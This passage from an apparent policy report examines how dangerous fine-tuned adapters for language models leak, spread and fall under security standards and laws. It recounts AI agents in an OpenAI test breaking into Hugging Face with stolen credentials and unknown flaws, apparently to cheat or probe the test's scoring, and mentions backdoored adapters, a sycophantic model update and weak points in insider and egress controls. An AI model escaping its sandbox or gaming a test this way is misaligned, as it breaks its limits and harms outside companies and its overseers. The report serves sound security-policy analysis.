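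Casper and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because the effect of filtering depends on what developers remove. Filtering seems to last when they remove an entire field of science or engineering, but it does less against narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

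Where filtering the training data works, it makes the public base model safer but a leaked adapter more valuable to outsiders. Fewer of them can make their own, because they would need the missing data and a long training run. The adapter also adds more capability, because the base model has so little to begin with. If other developers filter out the same material, their later models may not provide an equivalent either.

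A leaked adapter adds harm only if it works better than the attacker's alternatives. If the missing documents are public, an attacker could let the filtered model look them up, as Tse and colleagues note. The adapter would then add only the fluency that comes from learning the material in training. It adds the most risk when it contains unpublished expert knowledge.

### How long an advantage lasts

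An adapter loses its advantage when open models can do the same thing without it. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon that might happen.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not better by more than statistical error. If the open model has to score higher outright to count as having caught up, the lag is six months. On the index, open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

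Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include unreleased models.

For dangerous skills, a field-specific measure is more useful than a general index. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

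Suppose an adapter raises an open model to the level of the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the lag between open and closed models holds, ordinary open models will reach that level in roughly half a year. They would match a smaller improvement sooner. The best open models in Epoch AI's data rose from 146.5 points in December 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, so an adapter that added 5 points of general ability would have lost its lead in less than five months.

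The lag is a poor guide in three situations. An adapter trained on a laboratory's best private data might make a public base model more capable than any released closed model, and open models would then need longer to catch up. An adapter that supplies filtered knowledge might keep its advantage for years. Open developers may also become more cautious. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

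How much a half-year lead matters depends on the attack. Someone who steals a cyber adapter can use it the same day. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good open ones. A leaked adapter that gave a public base model the same skill would remove that time. Preparing a biological attack could take many months of laboratory work, so a four-month lead might end before the attacker had finished. The adapter's advice would still have helped, and better public models would continue to help afterwards.

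The public models available to attackers also keep improving. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Attackers with a public model that can do this gain less from a leaked cyber adapter than they would have a year earlier.

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that each release or leak adds to what is already available, so the next one seems to add less. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well. The same could happen with leaks, since a second dangerous adapter might add little to the first even though either could do harm.

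### When "catastrophic" is justified

A leaked adapter or diff for a public base could fairly be called catastrophic if all of these conditions held:

1. The adapted model gives real help towards mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Testers would need to measure this with the file loaded and with the tools an attacker would have.
2. The help goes well beyond what attackers can get from other public models, cheap fine-tunes and published documents.
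3. Most of the people who would misuse the file could not make an equivalent, and those who could are unlikely to publish one soon.
4. Enough of those people can run the base model.
5. The model's help removes the main obstacle to the attack. If an attacker still can't get the materials or do the laboratory work, better advice may change little.
6. The advantage lasts long enough for someone to carry out the attack, or at least to get past the steps where the help matters most.

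An adapter that only reduces refusals would rarely meet the second and third conditions, because others can make one quickly. It could come close to meeting them in the days after an unusually capable open model is released, before anyone else has published a version that refuses less. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. The first unrestricted version of a much stronger model would therefore matter more than earlier unrestricted versions have.

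The fine-tuned gpt-oss models did not meet the first condition by OpenAI's standard, and in biology they only partly met the second. An adapter that added unpublished expert knowledge to a strong, well-filtered open model would be more likely to meet both. A file that doesn't meet every condition is still worth protecting, because it could help criminals steal money or shut down a hospital's computers.

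## How do adapters get out, and can they be recalled?

An adapter can leak from anywhere it is stored, and one training project usually leaves files in many places. Suppose a team trains an adapter to test how well a model can attack computer networks. It tries six combinations of training data and learning rate and saves five checkpoints, or snapshots, from each run, for a total of 30. It then tests the best checkpoint on several machines and keeps everything else in case it has to repeat the work.

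The table follows this project from the training run to the archive. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. An experiment tracker is an online service that records the settings and results of training runs. A storage bucket is rented space in a data centre.

| Place | What the team keeps there | Files | Copies of the chosen adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Five checkpoints from each of six runs | 30 | 1 |
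| Experiment tracker | The last checkpoint of each run | 6 | 1 |
| Storage bucket | A copy of the whole training folder | 30 | 1 |
| Private hub repository | The chosen adapter and one earlier version | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluation machines | The chosen adapter, on each of four machines | 4 | 4 |
| Laptops | The chosen adapter, on two researchers' laptops | 2 | 2 |
| Archive | A backup of the storage bucket | 30 | 1 |
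| Total | | 104 | 11 |

Deleting the 11 copies of the chosen adapter would leave 93 other files. Some would probably be almost as capable, since the last checkpoints of a run tend to differ little. Even an early checkpoint might reduce refusals or bring out a hidden skill, because Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration.

The 104 files are 88 megabytes each, the size of a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, so together they take up about 9 gigabytes, less than one copy of the base model. If the team had saved full models instead, they would fill about 1.7 terabytes, and someone would soon ask the team to free up space. Adapters take up so little space that no one has much reason to delete them.

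### Keys published by accident

The tracker and the private hub are usually other companies' services, and anyone with the right key can log in from anywhere. In its November 2025 *Exposure Report*, the cloud-security company Wiz described a search for such keys from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It left out the few with no presence on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wiz searched old versions of the companies' code, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages, and found working keys or other verified secrets from 65 per cent of the companies.

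Wiz found that an unnamed company had left a Hugging Face access token in a deleted copy of a project. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found several of the company's employees' keys for Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, and these keys exposed the training data for many of the private models. A thief could use that data to train an equivalent adapter.

The 1,000 models were exposed, but Wiz found no evidence that an outsider had downloaded any of them, and it doesn't say how many were adapters. The token that gave access to the whole collection was only a few dozen characters long, smaller than nearly any adapter.

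A company can't judge its risk by how little code it publishes. The smallest company with a leak had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public projects and no exposed secrets, which Wiz takes as a sign that companies can prevent these leaks.

A company that learns of an exposed key can cancel it within minutes, which stops new downloads but doesn't recover files already taken. Some companies, including LangChain and ElevenLabs, fixed their leaks promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply.

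### Copies made by people with permission

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

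Mensch called it an old model, but according to The Decoder, it mostly matched or outperformed Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in early user tests.

Mistral had watermarked the leaked version and compressed it by rounding its weights. A watermark can help a company trace a leak, but this one didn't stop the file from spreading. Another user soon published a version converted back to an uncompressed format. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and the files were still on the site when VentureBeat's article appeared.

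The leaked file was a whole model, not an adapter. At four bits per weight, a model of this size takes about 35 gigabytes, while a rank-16 adapter on all the weight matrices in its layers takes about 0.4 gigabytes. The larger size did not deter the leaker, who already had a working copy, and limits on Mistral's own network would not have applied to a customer's machines. A small file size helps an outsider who has to get the file past a company's defences more than it helps an insider who already has it.

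The LLaMA leak of 2023 also came soon after a company began giving weights to selected outsiders. A developer that sends an elicited variant to outside testers takes the same risk, unless the testers can use it only through the developer's servers.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which stores customers' private files as well as public ones. OpenAI says the agents had gained internet access and inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions for ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. In one case, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

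OpenAI says the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat. METR investigated and concluded in August 2026 that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers. Under either explanation, the agents were not looking for dangerous adapters.

In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. A longer list appears in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), a blog post based on Hugging Face's later findings:

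- five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to test problems and their solutions
- one internal database
- service credentials and other secrets
- production clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services
- a small set of source-control repositories, which companies use to store software code
- records of searches on the server that handles datasets

No private model or adapter is on this list, but the agents may have reached more than it shows. Dubach points out that the five datasets are the customer content Hugging Face identified, not the full extent of the intrusion. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Those findings don't rule out the theft of private files, because someone can copy a file without altering it.

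The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, with credentials and access to production machines. They may have been able to reach private models but had no use for them, which would explain why none are on the list. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also got into Modal Labs, another technology company.

Customers could have prevented the token exposures by keeping their tokens safe, but that does not protect their files from an intruder who gets into the hub's internal systems. After the intrusion, Hugging Face could only advise its users to replace their tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

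### No known leak of a hazardous adapter

There appears to be no publicly known leak of an adapter or weight diff made to test a hazardous capability. The incidents above involved a general-purpose model, exposed keys and test data, but they show that the places where a team would store such an adapter do leak.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these files are safe. Developers have probably made few of them. A company might also fail to notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and may look like ordinary use in the access records. If it did notice, it would have commercial and security reasons not to disclose the theft.

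The Mistral and LLaMA leaks became public because someone posted the files for everyone to use. A thief who wanted a hazardous adapter for an attack would have no reason to post it.

### What is on the public hubs

Most adapters that outsiders can get were never secret, because their makers uploaded them. Lelle cites an estimate that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters without giving its source, but other figures make it plausible. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million models at around the start of 2025, and adapters made up 22 per cent of the repositories that Wang and colleagues sampled. Together, these figures imply about 260,000 adapters on Hugging Face alone, and the number has probably grown since.

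*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure, over 3,000 adapters for the Llama series. It cites Hugging Face's adapter lists for just three Llama models, so the two figures don't conflict.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also checked what the makers of 311 adapters had disclosed about their training data:

| Training data | Adapters | Share (per cent) |
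|---|---|---|
| Private | 221 | 71 |
| Public data, changed in ways the maker did not disclose | 55 | 18 |
| Fully public | 35 | 11 |

For about nine in ten adapters, outsiders can't find out exactly what training data was used. The maker may still describe the adapter's purpose accurately, but the hub and its users have to trust that description. If someone uploaded a stolen biology adapter under a dull name, its page wouldn't have to reveal what it was.

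Shared adapters can also endanger the people who download them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker can publish an adapter with a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Adapters that imitate real people

Image-model adapters provide the best evidence of what happens after release, because people have shared harmful ones openly on sites that count downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined models made to generate pictures of identifiable people. It focused on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

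Hawkins and colleagues collected the public record of every model that uploaders on Civitai had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads, and 80 per cent also had a LoRA tag. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The models averaged about 430 downloads each. The hundred most popular accounted for only about a tenth of the total, and the rest still averaged about 390, so the spread didn't depend on a few popular files.

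For a closer check, the team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open image models. They left out rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on their names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 were for making images of identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197.

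The large count relies on uploaders' tags, so it will wrongly include some models and miss others. Download counts also don't measure how many people have the models or how many copies still exist. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not measure how realistic or how sexual the results were. They expect that people trade many more models privately, including the worst kinds.

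New files appeared faster than any site could have removed them one at a time. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December alone. By then, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated identifiable people. Adapters for the older Stable Diffusion models don't work with Flux, but makers had built a new collection within five months. Many makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial gave the training time as 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

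A few people made a large share of the files. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, one was responsible for 975 models, while half had uploaded only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow the supply. A ban would not affect files that other people had already downloaded.

### What removal can achieve

When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, but they still found nearly 200 such models there. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the sample pictures on the page were acceptable. It also let people ask for their own likeness to be removed.

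Civitai was stricter about sexual material involving children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making such material, and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for producing photorealistic images of children. Checking uploads can apparently keep a category of files off a hub, but the same files may still circulate elsewhere.

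In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai went further and banned models of real people. Users began saving the files before they disappeared. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules didn't allow them either. That is about a seventh as many as Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to find and use, since Civitai had offered search, tags and an online image generator in one place.

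Small files make this kind of rescue easy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, put the typical image adapter at about 100 megabytes, while a full image model often takes more than 5 gigabytes. At that size, the 27,549 "Celebrity" models tagged as LoRAs would take up about 2.8 terabytes. One person could keep them all on a portable drive and upload them again after every ban.

To recall a file completely, its owner has to get rid of every copy. If there are n copies, and each has the same independent chance q of deletion, then

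chance that no copy survives = qⁿ

If each copy has a 99 per cent chance of being deleted, the chance of removing all 104 files in the illustrative project is only about 35 per cent. For a public adapter with 430 downloads, it is about 1 per cent. These figures assume that deletions are independent, but in practice a single forgotten backup in that project would preserve thirty files at once, and the chance of removing every copy is zero if even one person is determined to keep theirs.

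Casper and colleagues compare the release of gpt-oss-120b with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version because it controlled the model. It can't control copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded, and developers can't control downloaded copies of an adapter for an open-weight model either. If the base model is closed, its developer still controls access to it, and a leaked adapter doesn't work without it.

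A hub can also change an adapter before anyone can download it. Chen, Yang and colleagues designed LoRAShield for people who want to share an adapter, such as one trained on their own portrait, without letting others use it for pornography or defamation. The hub edits the adapter's weights so that it no longer produces the kinds of content its owner has ruled out. The edit takes about 14 seconds and doesn't need the original training pictures.

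They tested the method against people who reword their prompts or load a second adapter to restore the removed content, but not against people who train the edited adapter further. The method also works only for adapters with a harmless main purpose. An elicited variant's main purpose is the dangerous skill, so removing that skill would leave nothing worth sharing.

### How far this applies to language models

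Language-model adapters should spread in much the same way as image adapters, since they are about as easy to copy and no easier to recall. People also share harmful language models openly. These include the thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards and, according to recent work cited by Casper and colleagues, variants built specifically for malicious tasks.

Harmful language-model adapters would probably attract fewer users than image adapters do. Many people want to make pictures of celebrities, and the base models for that run on a good home computer. Far fewer people would want an adapter for biological weapons, and if its base model had a trillion weights, they would need to rent or buy servers to run it. The closest match to the image case is a language-model adapter that only reduces refusals, for a model small enough to run at home.

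Hawkins and colleagues could count the deepfake models because uploaders advertised them by name. People who obtained a model variant tuned to bring out hazardous capabilities would be more likely to share it privately, where nobody counts downloads, so a low public count would be weak evidence that few copies existed.

The two kinds of file also differ in how much a successful recall would achieve. Removing every copy of a celebrity adapter helps the person it depicts only until someone trains a new one, which takes 15 minutes. An adapter that took expert data and a large computing budget might have no replacement for months, so recovering every copy would prevent real harm. But its few holders would have a strong reason to keep it, because they would know how hard it was to replace.

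## Do security standards and laws cover adapters?

Security standards and AI laws mostly protect "models" or "model weights", and their definitions don't mention adapters or weight diffs. Whether a standard or law covers these files depends on how a reader interprets a few words, and the answer often changes when the base model is public.

Two hypothetical files help test whether the wording of security standards and laws covers adapters. A frontier developer trained the first, the closed-model adapter, on its own closed model to measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The second, the public-model adapter, gives an open-weight model the same kind of ability, and the team that made it has kept it private. A standard or law may cover such a file explicitly, cover it by inference because the wording fits, or not address it.

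### Are an adapter's numbers "weights"?

The broadest definition is in a report on open-weight models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, though the report places no duties on anyone. It describes weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the output, and it lists intermediate checkpoints and the weights of fine-tuned models among the types. A merged model fits this definition, and so does an adapter in use, because A and B help determine every output. A full diff is slightly harder to place because its entries come from a subtraction and were not adjusted directly in training, but it would make little sense to exclude a file that restores the fine-tuned weights.

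Company policies are voluntary, but they do lead to action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 safeguards the company switched on for Claude Opus 4. The security half protects model weights, which the report defines as "the trained numerical parameters that embody our AI's intelligence and capabilities". The closed-model adapter seems to fit this definition, since it consists of trained numerical parameters and carries a capability.

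Anthropic's stated reason for protecting weights applies less well to a closed-model adapter. A thief with the weights could run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring, but couldn't run anything with the adapter alone. Someone at the company could therefore argue in good faith that the adapter is ordinary confidential data, which Anthropic protects under other parts of its security programme.

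How adapters are classified affects where a company can store them. Anthropic's older ASL-2 rules, which ASL-3 builds on, limit the storage of weights to approved, restricted systems. If adapters count as weights, the laptops and the outside experiment tracker in the earlier illustrative project would be off limits unless the company had approved them. If adapters are ordinary research files, storing them there could be acceptable.

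OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and acknowledges that this may require a separate variant. The framework treats this variant as a way to measure the model and sets no separate security rules for it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to prevent theft of model weights. We can only infer that these frameworks cover adapters for closed models.

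RAND (2024), the US research organisation behind the most widely used security levels, aimed to protect "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". An adapter's parameters are learnable, but they modify the core capabilities rather than encode them. RAND chose weights because they combine the results of everything that is hard about training a model, including computing power, data and better algorithms. That reasoning applies on a smaller scale to an adapter from an expensive training run, and hardly at all to one that only reduces refusals.

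The same vocabulary now appears in law. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted during training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

That definition refers to numbers "in" a frontier model, which leaves it unclear whether a stored adapter is covered. The better reading is that it is, because the law counts later fine-tuning towards the computing power used to train a frontier model. The law therefore treats fine-tuning as part of the model's training, and the adapter holds the numbers which that training adjusted. A lawyer could still argue that these numbers are in the model only while the adapter is loaded, since they are otherwise stored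 in a separate file.

### What level of protection would follow

Counting as a weight doesn't settle how much protection a file gets. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and then defined five levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
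| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

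The levels are based on a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The team estimated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Many of these methods, such as stealing an employee's password, work as well on a small file as on a large one.

Developers refer to these levels when they decide how well to guard a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological weapons, and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

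- For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them.
- For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the industry. Its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses.
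- For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4, and its own plan includes ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic states that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Of Anthropic's two documents, the recommendations come closer to mentioning adapters. They call for preventing catastrophic harm through unauthorised access to models or modification of them, including through "stolen or modified model weights". That wording could cover a stolen adapter, which is a ready-made modification. It probably refers to a thief who takes a model and then retrains it, so applying it to adapters is also an inference, but a stronger one than the 2025 definition allows.

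All these schemes assign a level to a model, but none specifies whether an elicited variant has its own level. A variant of a closed model may not need one, because developers classify a model partly by what it can do after elicitation. A dangerous result from the adapted version would therefore raise the protection level of the base, and a security team could apply the same level to the adapter. This approach doesn't work for a public base, which has no protection level to apply.

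### Rules written with large files in mind

RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND expects its findings to apply to other frontier models with the same properties. An 88-megabyte adapter is far smaller, so some of the recommended measures may not work on it, even if its numbers count as weights.

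RAND left out a model's architecture because it is so much smaller than the weights that it could leave through a network or in an engineer's memory, and because many more staff need to know it. This reasoning also applies to the smallest adapters. An engineer could memorise the 26-byte mathematics adapter described earlier.

One of Anthropic's main ASL-3 controls, an egress limit, relies on a model's large size to make it hard to steal. Another control requires a second person's approval for any employee who needs access to the weights, regardless of file size. Whether an adapter counts as weights therefore matters more for the second control, because an egress limit would do little to protect an adapter even if it did count.

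One standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem in general terms. It is a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level, and it protects "covered models", which are "frontier AI models passing capability thresholds designated by the organization as requiring SL5 protection". It caps the amount of data that can leave a weight enclave, on the assumption that covered models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. It requires other controls where that assumption fails.

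An adapter is an obvious case in which it fails, but the condition doesn't mention adapters, and the draft leaves the choice of other controls to the organisation. The draft also lists the exact limits on outgoing data as an open question.

For the closed-model adapter, the draft offers three possible categories:

- It could be part of a covered model, if the organisation treats the base and its fine-tuned versions as one.
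- It could belong with research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, which the draft also counts as critical assets.
- It could be an output of the enclave. The draft protects outputs too, because an adversary could use them to copy or reverse-engineer a model, but outputs are also what the enclave is designed to let through.

The draft places fine-tuning inside the enclave, so the adapter would be created in the best-protected part of the network. While it stays there, it gets the enclave's protection whatever its category, but the choice of category matters once a tester asks to move it out.

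The draft is voluntary and aims at security that developers could switch on by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice among frontier developers falls short of SL5. Probably no developer, therefore, guards its adapters to this standard today.

### Staff with access to the weights

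The person who makes an elicited variant usually works on systems that hold the base model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard classifies insiders by this kind of access. It covers basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

An employee who fine-tunes Claude for a biology test would probably count as a sophisticated insider, unless the company has tools that let staff start a training run without any access to the systems that process the weights. If such employees do count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 isn't meant to stop the people best placed to copy the closed-model adapter. Controls such as second-person approval still apply to them and may deter some thefts, but the company doesn't have to show that these controls would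 stop them.

Anthropic made this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explains that the biological and chemical threat it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model. It considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. By this reasoning, the few employees capable of stealing a model make little difference to the risk.

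The argument works fairly well for the closed-model adapter, because one employee who took it would not give large numbers of people anything they could run. It works badly for the public-model adapter, because a single upload could give a usable model to everyone who already has the base. ASL-3 was not written for that file, since Anthropic's definition concerns its own AI, but a company that adopted the same exclusion for tests on open models would be relying on reasoning that doesn't fit them.

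The 2026 policy recommends stricter protection against insiders at the highest capability level, when models could automate AI research. Even malicious employees with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, should then gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The policy specifically mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and the unauthorised modification of models. An internal system that can load a biology adapter would be such a tool, and loading the adapter without permission would be such a modification. Anthropic's own plan for this level includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff.

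Other texts do cover insiders, the people who already have access. RAND's SL3 is meant to deal with them. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five sensitivity levels, with closer vetting and monitoring as access increases, and requiring two people to authorise critical operations on covered models. They doubt that private vetting can ever be enough against a hostile state, and list government involvement as an open question. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties.

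### When the base model is public

RAND excludes public models because once a model is available to everyone, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". That is right about the base model, but an adapter for a public model is not a copy of anything public. RAND also gives danger to public safety as a reason to treat a model's weights as critical, and the adapted model could meet that test even if the base did not. RAND therefore gives no reason to leave the adapter unprotected, but its security levels were not designed for adapters.

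Thiergart and colleagues are more flexible, because they let the organisation decide which models to cover. A developer could designate the adapted version of a public model if it was a frontier model and passed the chosen threshold. However, the draft contains no instruction to do so, and lower-risk models stay outside the weight enclaves.

The most important European text is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act itself is binding, and it requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

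Signatories to the code commit to protecting a model throughout its lifecycle, against both insiders and outsiders. This comfortably covers adapters for closed models, because the lifecycle includes development before and after release, when testers make these files. The code's commitments are also to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a developer would struggle to justify protecting the model but leaving its most dangerous adapter on a shared drive.

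The duty ends when the developer makes the model's parameters publicly available for download or securely deletes them. For the public-model adapter, everything depends on what counts as the model:

- If the adapted version is the same model as the base, the duty ended for both on the day the base came out.
- If it is a separate model, its own parameters have never been public, so the duty continues until the developer has deleted them securely.

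The code's purpose favours the second reading, since publishing a base model does nothing to reduce the danger of an unpublished adapter. But this commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. An adapted model might be better than every public model at biology and worse than several at everything else, and the exemption doesn't specify how to compare such models.

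The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI withheld are a real example of this. The European duty could have applied to them only if gpt-oss is large enough to have systemic risk.

The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and California's definition of a frontier model starts above 10²⁶. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger gpt-oss model. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so

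2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three-quarters of the European threshold and about a thirteenth of the Californian one. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could double the figure, but real training runs use the chip at well below its maximum speed, so the true total is probably lower. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. Without that designation, a hazardous adapter for gpt-oss would probably fall outside both laws because its base model is too small, however dangerous the two are together.

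For larger open models, SB 53 covers adapters more clearly than the European code does. It requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. An unreleased adapter for a public model fits that wording, whether or not it counts as a separate model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their security practices and follow them, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

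Both laws mainly bind the developer of the base model. An outside team that spends a few thousand dollars on an adapter doesn't become a frontier developer in California, because the definition depends on how much computing power that team used. In Europe, under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Most adapters use far less. A run with the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could pass that threshold, since a third of the illustrative $4.2 million training cost for gpt-oss is $1.4 million. Even then, the heavier security duties would apply only if the modified model counted as one with systemic risk.

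Neither SB 53 nor the European code guarantees that the public would hear of a theft. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the theft of an adapter that causes neither might never be reported to the state. The European code is stricter and asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

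New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so the same inferences and threshold problem should apply.

### Export rules

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an AI export rule that controlled model weights for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excluded published weights. By inference, it would have covered an adapter for such a closed model, either as part of the controlled weights or as a means of producing them. It was unclear whether the rule covered an unpublished adapter for a published base model.

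The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

Older export rules still require a licence to send any item under US export jurisdiction abroad, including an adapter or weight diff, if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it to develop chemical or biological weapons. The file's size and the computing power used to make it don't matter. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and it doesn't require anyone to store an adapter securely.

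The government has apparently used export powers against running models too. The siliconsandstudio newsletter *tech extra the model you downloaded* reports that a June 2026 order took two commercial frontier models offline worldwide for eighteen days because nobody could verify users' nationality quickly enough. If this is accurate, the order restricted access to a service and offers no guidance on weight files.

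### A law aimed at the file itself

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool for making child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers anything made or adapted to create these images or help create them, including programs and electronic data.

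An image adapter trained for that purpose clearly meets that definition, even though the file is small and can't produce an image without a base model that is itself public and legal. The definition depends on what someone made the file to do, so it applies whether or not the file's numbers count as weights.

The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the Lords. The offence takes effect only after the bill becomes an Act and ministers bring that provision into force.

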